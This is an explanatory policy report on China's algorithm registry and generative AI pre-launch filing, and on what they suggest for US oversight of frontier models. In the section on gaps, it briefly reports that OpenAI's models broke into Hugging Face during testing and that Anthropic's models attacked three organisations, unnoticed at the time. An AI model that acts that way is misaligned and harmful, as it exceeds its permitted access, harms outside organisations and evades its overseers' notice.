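# China's algorithm registry and pre-launch AI approval as models for overseeing frontier AI

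## Registration, approval and the questions to ask of any such system

China keeps a state register of algorithms and reviews generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, before their developers may offer them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs both procedures. It opened the register in 2022 and began the reviews in 2023. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules to their political origins and concludes that their overriding aim was to control information. But the procedures also give the Chinese state a record of who offers which models and the power to hold back a launch. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes the governments of both China and the United States as wanting, by mid-2026, a say in when the most powerful models are released and who may use them.

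Both sides of the debate in Washington now cite the Chinese system. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that more than 700 large models had completed the Chinese filing by the end of 2025, and take this as proof that review before launch can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, argues more cautiously that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones under rules far heavier than anything Washington was considering, but that the rules did not cause this and the United States should not simply imitate them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) defends a US safety test for Chinese models as a condition of entry on grounds of reciprocity, since China screens every model that a foreign company wants to offer there.

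Critics draw the opposite lesson. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that China's light registration requirement became a licensing regime once regulators began to withhold approval, and that an American review could go the same way. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, cites China as a rival rather than a precedent. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the American lead at six to nine months and warns that an approval agency could squander it. His objection applies to any such review, whether or not it follows China's model.

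### Frontier models and the case for early notice

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Frontier models are hard to define in law because the standard changes as models improve. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a draft on technology exports that Chinese ministries produced in October 2026. The draft would cover models trained on data that the state deems important if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. A developer can count parameters before release, but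 it cannot know a model's usage rank until people use it. The US relies on the judgement of the director of the National Security Agency, who designates the models that qualify under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Compliance Week, 2026). To do this, the agency must already know a good deal about the models.

US officials want early notice of new models mainly because of computer security. In the spring of 2026 the developer Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, opposes government approval but accepts that the worry is legitimate, and cites Anthropic's view that such systems may now outdo all but the most skilled humans at this work. With a few weeks' notice, an agency can help hospitals, banks and power companies repair their systems before attackers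 have the same tool, even if it has no power to stop the launch. The policy researcher Helen Toner wrote, in an article that Encode reposted, that the US cybersecurity agency CISA should have had early access to Mythos for this purpose, and that an advisory role could be preferable to a veto.

Some releases also cannot be reversed. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI published the weights (the trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3. Anyone can now download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and no authority can recall the copies.

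### Five powers over a model

A state can hold five separate powers over a model, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

A regulator can have three powers over an AI model. It can record that the model exists and who runs it, which doesn't show whether the model is safe. It can demand documents, but it then depends on the developer having kept honest records. It can also test the model itself. Unlike the first two powers, testing requires skilled staff and access to the model.

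The state can refuse or delay a product's release. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and delay alone can matter a great deal. In the memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) favours mandatory vetting but concedes that the FDA can take years, citing a sunscreen ingredient that it cleared in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The state can also withdraw a product already on sale, as when a regulator orders the recall of cars with faulty airbags.

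A government can have some of these powers without the others. No US agency approves a new car model the way the FDA approves a drug, although Sexton groups cars with medicines and nuclear energy as things the United States vets before they reach the public. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator tests samples and can force a recall. Cars are therefore a precedent for testing and withdrawal, but a poor one for a veto. Similarly, in June 2026 the US government had no statutory power to approve AI models but made Anthropic withdraw two. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The models stayed offline for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

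Registration, in the general sense, means that a developer gives a government information about a model but doesn't need the government's permission to release it. Licensing means that a developer may not build or release a model until a public authority permits it. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes the older American example, which concerns encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, and the rules required him first to register as an arms dealer and then to obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech.

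Registration can lead to approval. When China's Ministry of Commerce published its export draft on 16 October 2026, it opened a consultation on the restrictions but required exporters to register their transfers at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this interim register as a way to collect data before the state decides what to license. The ministry announced the intended licences along with the register, whereas Loesel worries about a register whose founders announce no plans for licensing.

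Under de facto licensing, which falls between registration and formal licensing, developers wait for government consent although no law expressly requires it. Section 3(c) of the June order excludes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this the order's most important clause. The Hoover Institution accordingly describes the order's purpose as visibility into what new models can do. Yet six weeks after the order, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was choosing which companies could use the models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. The liberal Center for American Progress and *What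 Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both call the result de facto licensing.

Because the wording of a rule cannot settle such a dispute, it helps to ask what happens to a developer that files its papers, hears nothing and launches anyway. Under registration nothing happens, while under licensing the developer has broken the law. Under de facto licensing, it has broken no rule about release but has reason to expect that officials will use some other measure against it, such as an export control.

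### The Chinese procedures and the two risks

The comparison refers repeatedly to three Chinese procedures. The algorithm registry is the CAC database in which providers file information about algorithms that can influence public opinion. The generative AI filing is the review that a public-facing generative AI service must complete with the CAC before launch. Application registration is a lighter procedure, run by local CAC offices, for products that directly call a model already on file.

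All three serve content security, the regulatory aim of keeping prohibited material, above all politically prohibited material, out of what a service shows or generates. The tests for the generative AI filing include questions on topics such as "incitement to subvert state power", but also on age discrimination. American proposals instead address catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass harm, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Catastrophic risk is narrower than "AI risk" in general. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes, also counts mass job displacement among the risks of frontier systems, and no pre-launch test of a single model could measure that.

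A state can use the same power to address either risk. A chatbot that answers every political question as the CAC wants may still help an attacker write malicious code, and a model with no dangerous skills may fail the Chinese test because of a sentence about the Party. The number of filed models is therefore evidence of how much reviewing a state can do, but not evidence that the review has caught anything dangerous in the American sense.

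### Seven questions for every case

Laws and proposals called "registration" or "approval" can differ in almost everything but the name. Seven questions show how they differ: what triggers the duty to register or seek approval, what the developer must file, who tests the system, what standard it is tested against, whether the state can refuse, whether the state must give reasons and allow an appeal, and what the rules don't cover.

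Which developers a system covers depends on what triggers its requirements. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) explains that China's generative AI rules apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. The rules can therefore cover a modest public chatbot but not a far more capable model inside a laboratory. The US order is based on capability, but it is unclear which models it covers. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still counted the list of covered models among the unknowns. The information developers must file matters just as much. A name and a contact address let a regulator find a company, while training data sources and test results might let it judge a product if its staff can understand them. At their first meetings with companies about the registry, CAC officials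 reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies resorted to metaphors.

Testing may fall to the developer, a public laboratory or a private auditor, and each arrangement has a known weakness. Developers would be judging their own work. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers far too small for systematic work. Auditors paid by developers may approve systems without proper scrutiny. Developers that signed a White House accord have nonetheless agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* observes that, in both countries, the skill to test and the authority to act often belong to different bodies.

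A test also needs a standard that developers can read. The Legal 500 distinguishes China's mandatory technical standards from its recommended ones. The recommended standards have no legal force, but regulators widely use them to judge compliance, so ignoring them is risky. In the United States, the White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation had complained in June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer must do to satisfy the framework.

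If the state can refuse approval, it also matters whether it must give reasons and whether anyone can overrule it. Sexton notes that the administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's model without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe. He also asks whether officials would have treated a comparable OpenAI model the same way, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot answer that without written reasons, which is the practical case for requiring them. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that an approval agency would punish politically disfavoured companies, and considers the risk especially high for products that generate speech.

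The last question is what a system misses even when everyone obeys it. A review tied to release does not cover internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the website Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic later reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. Just Security points out that neither company noticed at the time. A review before public launch would have come after both incidents. Open weights are a second gap, because a state can delay their publication but cannot undo it. Updates are a third. Developers revise models after launch, and approval of one version is weak evidence about the next, so Sexton wants testing to continue for as long as a model is in use.

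### Borrowed, resembles, should avoid

Writers who connect a Western rule with China may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A claim that a Western proposal was borrowed from China needs documentary evidence, such as a drafter who cites the Chinese rule, a legislative record that discusses it or a text that copies its wording. It is not enough that the proposal resembles the Chinese rule and came later, because most Western proposals have closer precedents. Loesel himself compares the 2026 review with a Biden administration order that required developers to share safety test results. The phrase "FDA for AI" refers to an American agency, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took as his model the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Sheehan recommended borrowing in 2023, when he wrote that other countries could learn from the structure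 of China's rules while rejecting their content, but his recommendation is not evidence that anyone followed it.

Two oversight systems resemble each other in function if they give the state the same power at the same moment. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, the newsletter writer carvao draws the comparison carefully, arguing that the regimes differ in purpose but that both states want to see powerful models earlier because enforcement after release may come too late. Such a comparison is not very useful unless it specifies what the systems share. Graylin and Rosenwasser put China's compulsory filing and the voluntary American review in the same row of a table, under the heading of review before release. The two are similar in timing, but on paper they differ in the power to refuse, which is what critics and supporters are arguing about.

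To argue that other governments should avoid China's system, one must show that its design causes harm, and not merely that the country running it does. Loesel identifies a plausible harm, the slide from registration to a veto. To apply his warning to Washington, he would have to show that some feature of the procedure caused the slide, such as a rule that a filing takes effect only when officials acknowledge it. A one-party state with a censorship apparatus might have turned any procedure into a veto. The evidence on delay is firmer. In his 2026 commentary, Sheehan reports that the testing requirements left some Chinese companies waiting several months for clearance and led others to abandon generative AI for industrial applications. These effects follow from the design, and a country that copied it could expect some of them. It is harder to establish whether they held back Chinese AI as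 a whole, because the companies that stayed also had strong engineers and, in Sheehan's account, regulators became quicker and more reasonable with practice.

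## The algorithm registry and what it tells the Chinese state

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) traces the algorithm registry back to the Chinese Communist Party's response to Toutiao, a news app ByteDance created in 2012. For most of its time in power, the Party could hold a person responsible whenever a newspaper or website gave a story prominence. Toutiao had no such person because an algorithm picked stories to match each user's interests. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December of that year, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that his company did not want to teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial calling for editors-in-chief who could "guard, guide, and lead". In April 2018 the CAC ordered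 app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

A rule for the whole industry came only on 31 December 2021, when the CAC and three other agencies signed provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a news feed, a video app or a list of search results. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022, and the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) still list them first among China's AI rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Article 11, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires providers to let staff intervene by hand and to fill front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows with material that fits "mainstream value orientations". In effect, it legally requires companies to do the work of the editor-in-chief whom Zhang had declined to appoint.

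Other articles have little to do with news. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work by algorithm to protect their workers' pay and rest. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the reason for this requirement was a September 2020 story in the magazine *Renwu*. It described how the algorithms of China's two dominant food-delivery platforms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's habits. Article 17 lets users switch recommendations off or delete the tags that a platform has attached to them. DigiChina notes that the final text dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags.

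Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces the regulation to public anger over prices and delivery work. Sheehan's chronology makes that origin unlikely, since the Party's campaign against Toutiao began almost four years before the *Renwu* story. But the anger does explain why the rules and the registry cover much more than news.

### The duty to file

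The Chinese state has long kept registers of construction projects, published books and car colours. The Chinese term is *beian* (备案), a filing for the record. Sheehan says such registers are explicitly not licensing systems, and the 2022 rules also distinguish filing from licensing. Article 13 requires a permit for providers that carry online news, while Article 24 requires only a filing.

Under Article 24, a provider has ten working days from the start of its service to file. It must give its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If any of this changes, it has ten working days from the change to amend the filing. Article 25 gives the CAC or its provincial office 30 working days to respond. If the filing is complete, officials must issue a filing number and publish the entry. If something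 is missing, they must tell the provider and explain why. The text gives no other ground for refusal. A service could therefore run lawfully for two weeks before its provider files and for another six before officials respond.

Article 27 also requires providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", but sets no date for it. Under Article 28, the authorities can also assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for fixing problems, and the provider must supply technical and data support. The penalties for failing to file are light. Officials first issue a warning and an order to correct the failure. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000.

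Both duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, by 王 and 杨, quotes the CAC rules on security assessments that the phrase comes from. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreams and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity. 王 and 杨 advise companies to read this broadly, because almost any service that provides information to the public may qualify. The first batch of filings included an app that recommended parenting tips. Whether the duties apply therefore depends on a system's audience, regardless of how capable the system is.

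In January 2023 the CAC extended the duty to synthetic media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". Tencent's research institute had promoted that term as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes", and it had a wider definition. In the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 23 covers the generation of text, including question-and-answer dialogue, as well as images, voices and video. The rules therefore already covered chatbots when the agencies signed them, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

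These rules changed the registry in two ways. Article 19 requires filings from "technical supporters" as well as public-facing companies, so a firm that supplies a model to other businesses must also appear. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer chatbot ERNIE and another for the version it sells to companies, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. Article 13 requires app stores to check a service's assessments and filings and to keep violators off the market. This makes the ten-day grace period less useful to developers, because an app store has a legal reason to ask for the filing number before listing an app. The duty to notify therefore works somewhat like a requirement to get permission, even though no official refuses anything.

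### What the provider tells the state

The rules give little detail about what a filing contains. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found more in the user manual the CAC posted on the registry's website. They compared the manual's screenshots of the forms with the first 30 entries, which the CAC had published in August 2022.

| What the provider supplies | Who can read it |
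|---|---|
| Six short answers, including the algorithm's basic principles and how it operates | The public and the state |
| The name and source of every training dataset, whether open-source or built by the company | The state only |
| Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information | The state only |
| The security self-assessment, uploaded as a PDF | The state only |
| Sections headed "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" | Unknown: the manual shows the headings but not the forms |

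The public part of the registry contains little detail. Weibo, a social media platform, described its hot-search list as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction coefficient. Sheehan and Du note that an outsider could have guessed this. Some entries do contain checkable claims. For example, the delivery platform Meituan wrote that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest.

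The state learns more, especially about data. A list of training datasets and their sources would let an official ask whether a model was trained on material the CAC objects to. The self-assessment is harder to judge, because nobody outside the process has seen what it must contain. Sheehan later suggested that the CAC had modelled it on a 2018 assessment document for services that influence opinion, which would suggest that it mainly concerns content security. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication. The list does not include the algorithm itself. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the registry gives the government direct access to companies' code, which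 some observers had assumed it would.

Chinese legal scholars also criticize the filing system. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the legal nature of the filing is disputed, the limits of what companies must submit are unclear, and there is no proper mechanism for disclosure. 刘 wants the law to treat a filing as a factual administrative act, which generally means one that is not meant to create or remove rights. The filing number would then only confirm that a company had filed. Scholars still had to argue for this three years after the rules took effect, which suggests that practice had moved away from it.

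### A tool for later regulations

Officials learned little from the registry's first entries, but Sheehan argued in his 2023 overview that the registry was valuable as "regulatory scaffolding". Once the state has a standard disclosure form, a website to receive it and companies used to filling it in, each new regulation can refer to the registry and add requirements. Officials also learn with each round which questions to ask. The system is somewhat clumsy, though. Because its basic unit is the algorithm, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, including separate ones for its recommendations and its content filter.

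Later regulations largely support his view. The synthetic media rules and the 2023 generative AI measures both reused the trigger phrase and the filing duty, and Article 17 of the 2023 measures refers providers back to the 2022 rules. But Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that regulators had created a separate generative AI filing, with its own documents and tests, rather than just adding questions to the old form, and that the original registration remained "largely a formality". So the new procedure adopted the registry's legal duty and trigger but left the database mostly unchanged.

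A register makes the next rule quicker to write, because the duty to register and the list of companies already exist. It doesn't supply the staff or the tests that a more demanding review needs.

### What the public records show

The CAC publishes running totals of the generative AI services filed with it. The total was 64 in December 2023, according to a CAC report summarised in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). Bit Wise gives 190 for August 2024 (the CAC's report has 188), and the total was 302 at the end of that year. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) puts it at 346, including DeepSeek, at the end of March 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025.

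Growth then accelerated. Digital Policy Alert lists 48 new filings for January and February 2026, and its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. The total was 988 in June. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 completed filings as of 31 October, along with 955 application registrations.

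These are counts of services, so they overstate the number of separate models. The 955 registered products run, by definition, on models that somebody else has filed, and many of the 1,245 are adaptations of a few open models. The totals also leave out failed filings, because the government publishes only successful ones, and they don't show how many public services ignore the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products. That is several times the number of services on record, but it isn't a count of missing filings, because a product can break Chinese rules in many ways.

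In *China's AI Landscape*, the most detailed outside analysis of the records, Qian examined more than 6,000 entries up to November 2025. She used the generative AI filings and registrations to establish who had built or deployed what, where and when. These cover companies that trained or fine-tuned a model as well as those that only used an existing one. To see what the leading developers were building, she used the algorithm registry's synthetic media entries, which describe individual functions such as generating text, images or video. She left out the entries for recommendation algorithms.

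Qian's main finding is that private companies have dominated both development and deployment since 2023, which contradicts the image of a centrally directed race. State-owned firms are further down the list, with three models on file from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the Inspur group. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer-service bots. Among the leading developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on large general-purpose text models, but most others filed specialised products for shopping, entertainment or office work. Filings clustered in certain places, which she attributes to local governments using money to compete for AI companies.

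Few other governments could produce such useful knowledge about an industry from their own files. Qian's analysis includes three caveats that matter for using the data beyond this purpose. An entry usually represents a family of models rather than a single version. The system covers only services that could affect public discussion in China. And because approval typically takes two to five months, the date of an entry is weak evidence of when a model was finished.

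### One entry for V3 and R1

DeepSeek illustrates the first caveat. The company released its general model V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 builds on V3 but works through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. For anyone tracking capabilities, R1 was the more important release. The records list both models under a single entry, "DeepSeek", which dates from the company's first filing. The later versions V3.1 and V3.2 have no separate entries either. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi follow the same pattern.

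R1's release did show up in other companies' entries. Qian found a rise in deployments about three months after the release and a rise in newly developed models after about six. The first rise fits reports that companies hurried to put DeepSeek into their products, and the second fits a rush among rivals to respond. An analyst with only the records could have seen in spring 2025 that something had happened, but not which model had caused it.

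The rules do not clearly allow developers to leave these updates unreported. Article 24 requires developers to amend a filing within ten working days when the filed information changes, and a new version with new training data would seem to change it. Qian writes that the synthetic media filings were meant to track updates, but that only a few developers refiled, and only in 2022 and 2023. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 also suggests that few developers report updates. In those two months, 133 services completed the filing but only one already on record changed its details, though Chinese developers revise their models far more often than that.

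Officials may still know about an update that is missing from the records. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, much like the agency's relationship with social media platforms. But what officials learn in a phone call is not in the register, so another agency or an official's successor cannot look it up.

### Models that never enter the registry

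Internal use is the registry's largest gap. Article 2 of the 2022 rules applies to algorithms that provide internet information services to users, and Article 24 narrows this to services that can influence or mobilise the public. A company whose own engineers use an unreleased model provides no such service, and neither does a laboratory that trains a model for research. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise points out that some may never have meant to put theirs online, so developers that had not filed were not necessarily evading the rules.

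Military research is outside the registry for the same reason. The 2022 rules contain no military exemption, and none is needed, because a system that analyses satellite images for the army has no public users whose opinions it could sway. Qian names the military as an example of the non-public research missing from the records. The CAC's register therefore provides no information about the state's own most sensitive work, and the small number of state entries doesn't show how much AI the state is building.

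Article 2 limits the 2022 rules to services within mainland China, and the synthetic media rules, as reproduced in Sidley (2022), are similarly limited to Chinese territory. A Beijing company that offers a chatbot only to users in Indonesia therefore has nothing to file under either. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may launch overseas first while they wait for clearance at home. In that case, foreigners would be using the model before it entered the Chinese registry or reached the Chinese public.

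It is harder to tell how the rules apply to open weights, because both sets of rules regulate services and a downloadable file of parameters does not answer users' questions by itself. The synthetic media rules do cover organisations that give "technical support" to a service, and one could argue that a developer supports everyone who builds on its published weights. But the definition does not mention publication, and a developer that posts a file may never learn who uses it. The duty falls more clearly on a company that downloads the weights and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. Qian's data include such deployments, even where the company did not change the model. The register can therefore show part of a model's spread within China, but not copies on private machines or on servers abroad.

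The CAC has narrowed a gap that Sheehan noted in 2023. The synthetic media rules covered only services provided over the internet, so a model that ran entirely on a user's own device could fall outside them. The November 2026 notice includes three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship, all under the generative AI filing. Regulators have extended the system to new kinds of product, but so far only to products for the public.

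### How much visibility this provides

If an official in Beijing worried that a new model could help an attacker break into a power grid, model-level visibility would let the official look up that model, learn what it can do and find out who is running it. But if the model is Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the company has followed the pattern Qian found, the official will see an entry for "Kimi" from an earlier generation, along with the developer's name, an old list of datasets and an old self-assessment. None of the fields that Sheehan and Du describe records how much computing power was used in training or whether the developer tested for dangerous skills.

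The entry is still useful because it lets the official know whom to call, and Article 28 obliges the company to help. Under Article 21 of the synthetic media rules, the authorities can ask a provider to suspend new user sign-ups or other functions if they find larger security risks. Sheehan and Du similarly argue that officials did not know what information they lacked before the early registry, and that even a bare outline of the industry helped them see where to ask for more. A government without such a list would first have to find out which companies matter.

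The register is of little help in identifying who develops the most capable models, because there are few such developers and everyone in the field can name them. The open questions are what a model can do before its release, how the company uses it internally and how well it guards the weights, and the register was not designed to cover any of these. It is more useful for identifying the smaller companies that adapt and deploy other people's models, because there are too many for officials to remember.

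The Chinese law article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* criticises the authorities for neglecting their duties in the filing process and proposes a mechanism for sharing filed information among government departments. If departments don't already share this information, specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons elsewhere in the government may not see what the CAC collects. A country that wanted a register for catastrophic risk could keep the Chinese form, with its filing number and confidential annexes. But it would have to replace the trigger for filing with one based on what a model can do, and require a new entry for each major version.

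## The generative AI filing and how it became approval before launch

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 6 required companies to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file their algorithms before offering a service to the public. Other articles gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited material, required them to collect their users' real identities, and set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations.

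Seven agencies, led by the CAC, issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Most of the changes from the draft favoured developers. The agencies dropped the fine and the real-name rule, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). After the public consultation they also dropped the three-month deadline, according to Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (2025). The draft had required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text asks for effective measures to improve accuracy. The law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the result more tolerant of immature services. Some Chinese scholars had wanted such tolerance. Wang Liming, a prominent jurist, argued that the greatest danger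 for China was falling behind technologically.

The agencies gave up less than this list suggests. The Library of Congress lists the providers' responsibility for lawful training data as deleted, but Article 7 of the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), still requires data and foundation models "that have lawful sources". Zou and Zhang explain that before the measures, Chinese law generally held a technical service liable only if it knew, or should have known, about someone else's illegal content. Article 9 denies chatbot companies that defence by treating the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates.

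Article 2 of the final Measures also expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The draft was unclear on this point. Its English translation covers research and development as well as public services, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only developers who serve the public.

The Measures did not settle who counts as the public. Zou and Zhang take them to exclude enterprise and industrial uses. But an employee of a Beijing firm that sells software to businesses told L-squared, in *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, that "the public" could include the staff of business customers. L-squared adds that 50 of the 151 synthetic media algorithms on the CAC's lists of June and August 2023 were aimed at businesses. Those filings are weak evidence, because the synthetic media rules also cover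 companies that supply technology to other companies. Still, the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 had also heard of the Measures being applied to enterprise products. By every account, a tool that a company builds for its own employees is exempt.

### What Article 17 requires

The filing duty comes from a single sentence in Article 17, which requires providers of generative AI services that can influence or mobilise the public to carry out security assessments under "relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The sentence doesn't mention a licence. Permits are mentioned only in Article 23, which requires providers to obtain one where another law or administrative regulation calls for it.

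The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts, and the final Measures dropped the draft's phrase about submitting an assessment before serving the public. On a literal reading, the agencies moved the algorithm filing from before launch to after it, but in practice the CAC required approval before launch.

The reference to unnamed "state provisions" left room for this, whereas the draft had named a set of 2018 rules on security assessments. In the summer of 2023, some lawyers called the new review "security assessment 2.0" because officials were falling back on a 2018 procedure for new technologies, in which the police also took part. The CAC then developed its own review and ran it alone. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

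### From first filing to filing number

Since the procedure grew out of practice, the best descriptions come from people who guide companies through it. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) describes the process two years later on behalf of a consultancy that sells help with it. Lawyers and consultants both earn more if the procedure is hard, so their descriptions call for some caution, but the two accounts agree on the main steps.

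A company normally makes the ordinary algorithm filing for the registry first. A public-facing generative product then also needs the generative AI filing, and practitioners call the two together "double filing" (双备案). In 2024 the lawyers disagreed about whether companies applied for the generative AI filing themselves or waited for the CAC to ask. According to Sabio, by 2026 a company asks the CAC office in its home province for the current requirements, because no public national checklist covers every province.

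The application has five main attachments:

- a security self-assessment;
- the service agreement that users must accept;
- the rules given to the workers who label training data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- a set of test questions.

Sabio adds a description of the model's architecture, version, training methods and computing resources, along with the sources, languages and scale of its training data. This file is much more detailed than the one for an ordinary registry entry.

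The company also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can question the model before the public can. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing, but they could not name the agencies involved. The CAC doesn't publish the testers' questions. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay is a self-assessment that describes a safeguard that is missing from the live product or doesn't work.

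If the testers are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. It is less clear whether the provincial office or the central CAC then makes the decision. Some of the lawyers said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the provinces only forwarded the documents to the central CAC. The forwarding suggests that the central CAC decides, but practice might differ by province, according to Bit Wise. At the end, the company receives a filing number, which it must display in its product. The provincial office announces the filing, and the central CAC adds it to a national list.

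The generative AI filing takes longer than the 30 working days that the 2022 rules allow officials. In late 2023 L-squared cited a news report that registration took two to three months and that one company employee was in touch with regulators almost three times a week. Qian analysed the records and found that the filing took two to five months for models that companies developed themselves. In August 2026 Sabio still wrote that it took "several months" and warned that no processing time is guaranteed. Repeated correction could explain the delay, since officials can treat a file as incomplete until the company makes the changes they want to the model.

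### Why no company formally fails

One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that companies can't really fail the generative AI filing. A company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again, and some may keep doing this for a long time.

This is convenient for both sides at first, because the company avoids a public rejection and the officials avoid having to defend one. But it also means that no document records a refusal. Suppose officials tell a company in the tenth week that its chatbot still handles some historical questions badly. The company has an instruction to keep working, but its application is still open on paper, so it can't show a court or a senior official when or why the CAC refused its product.

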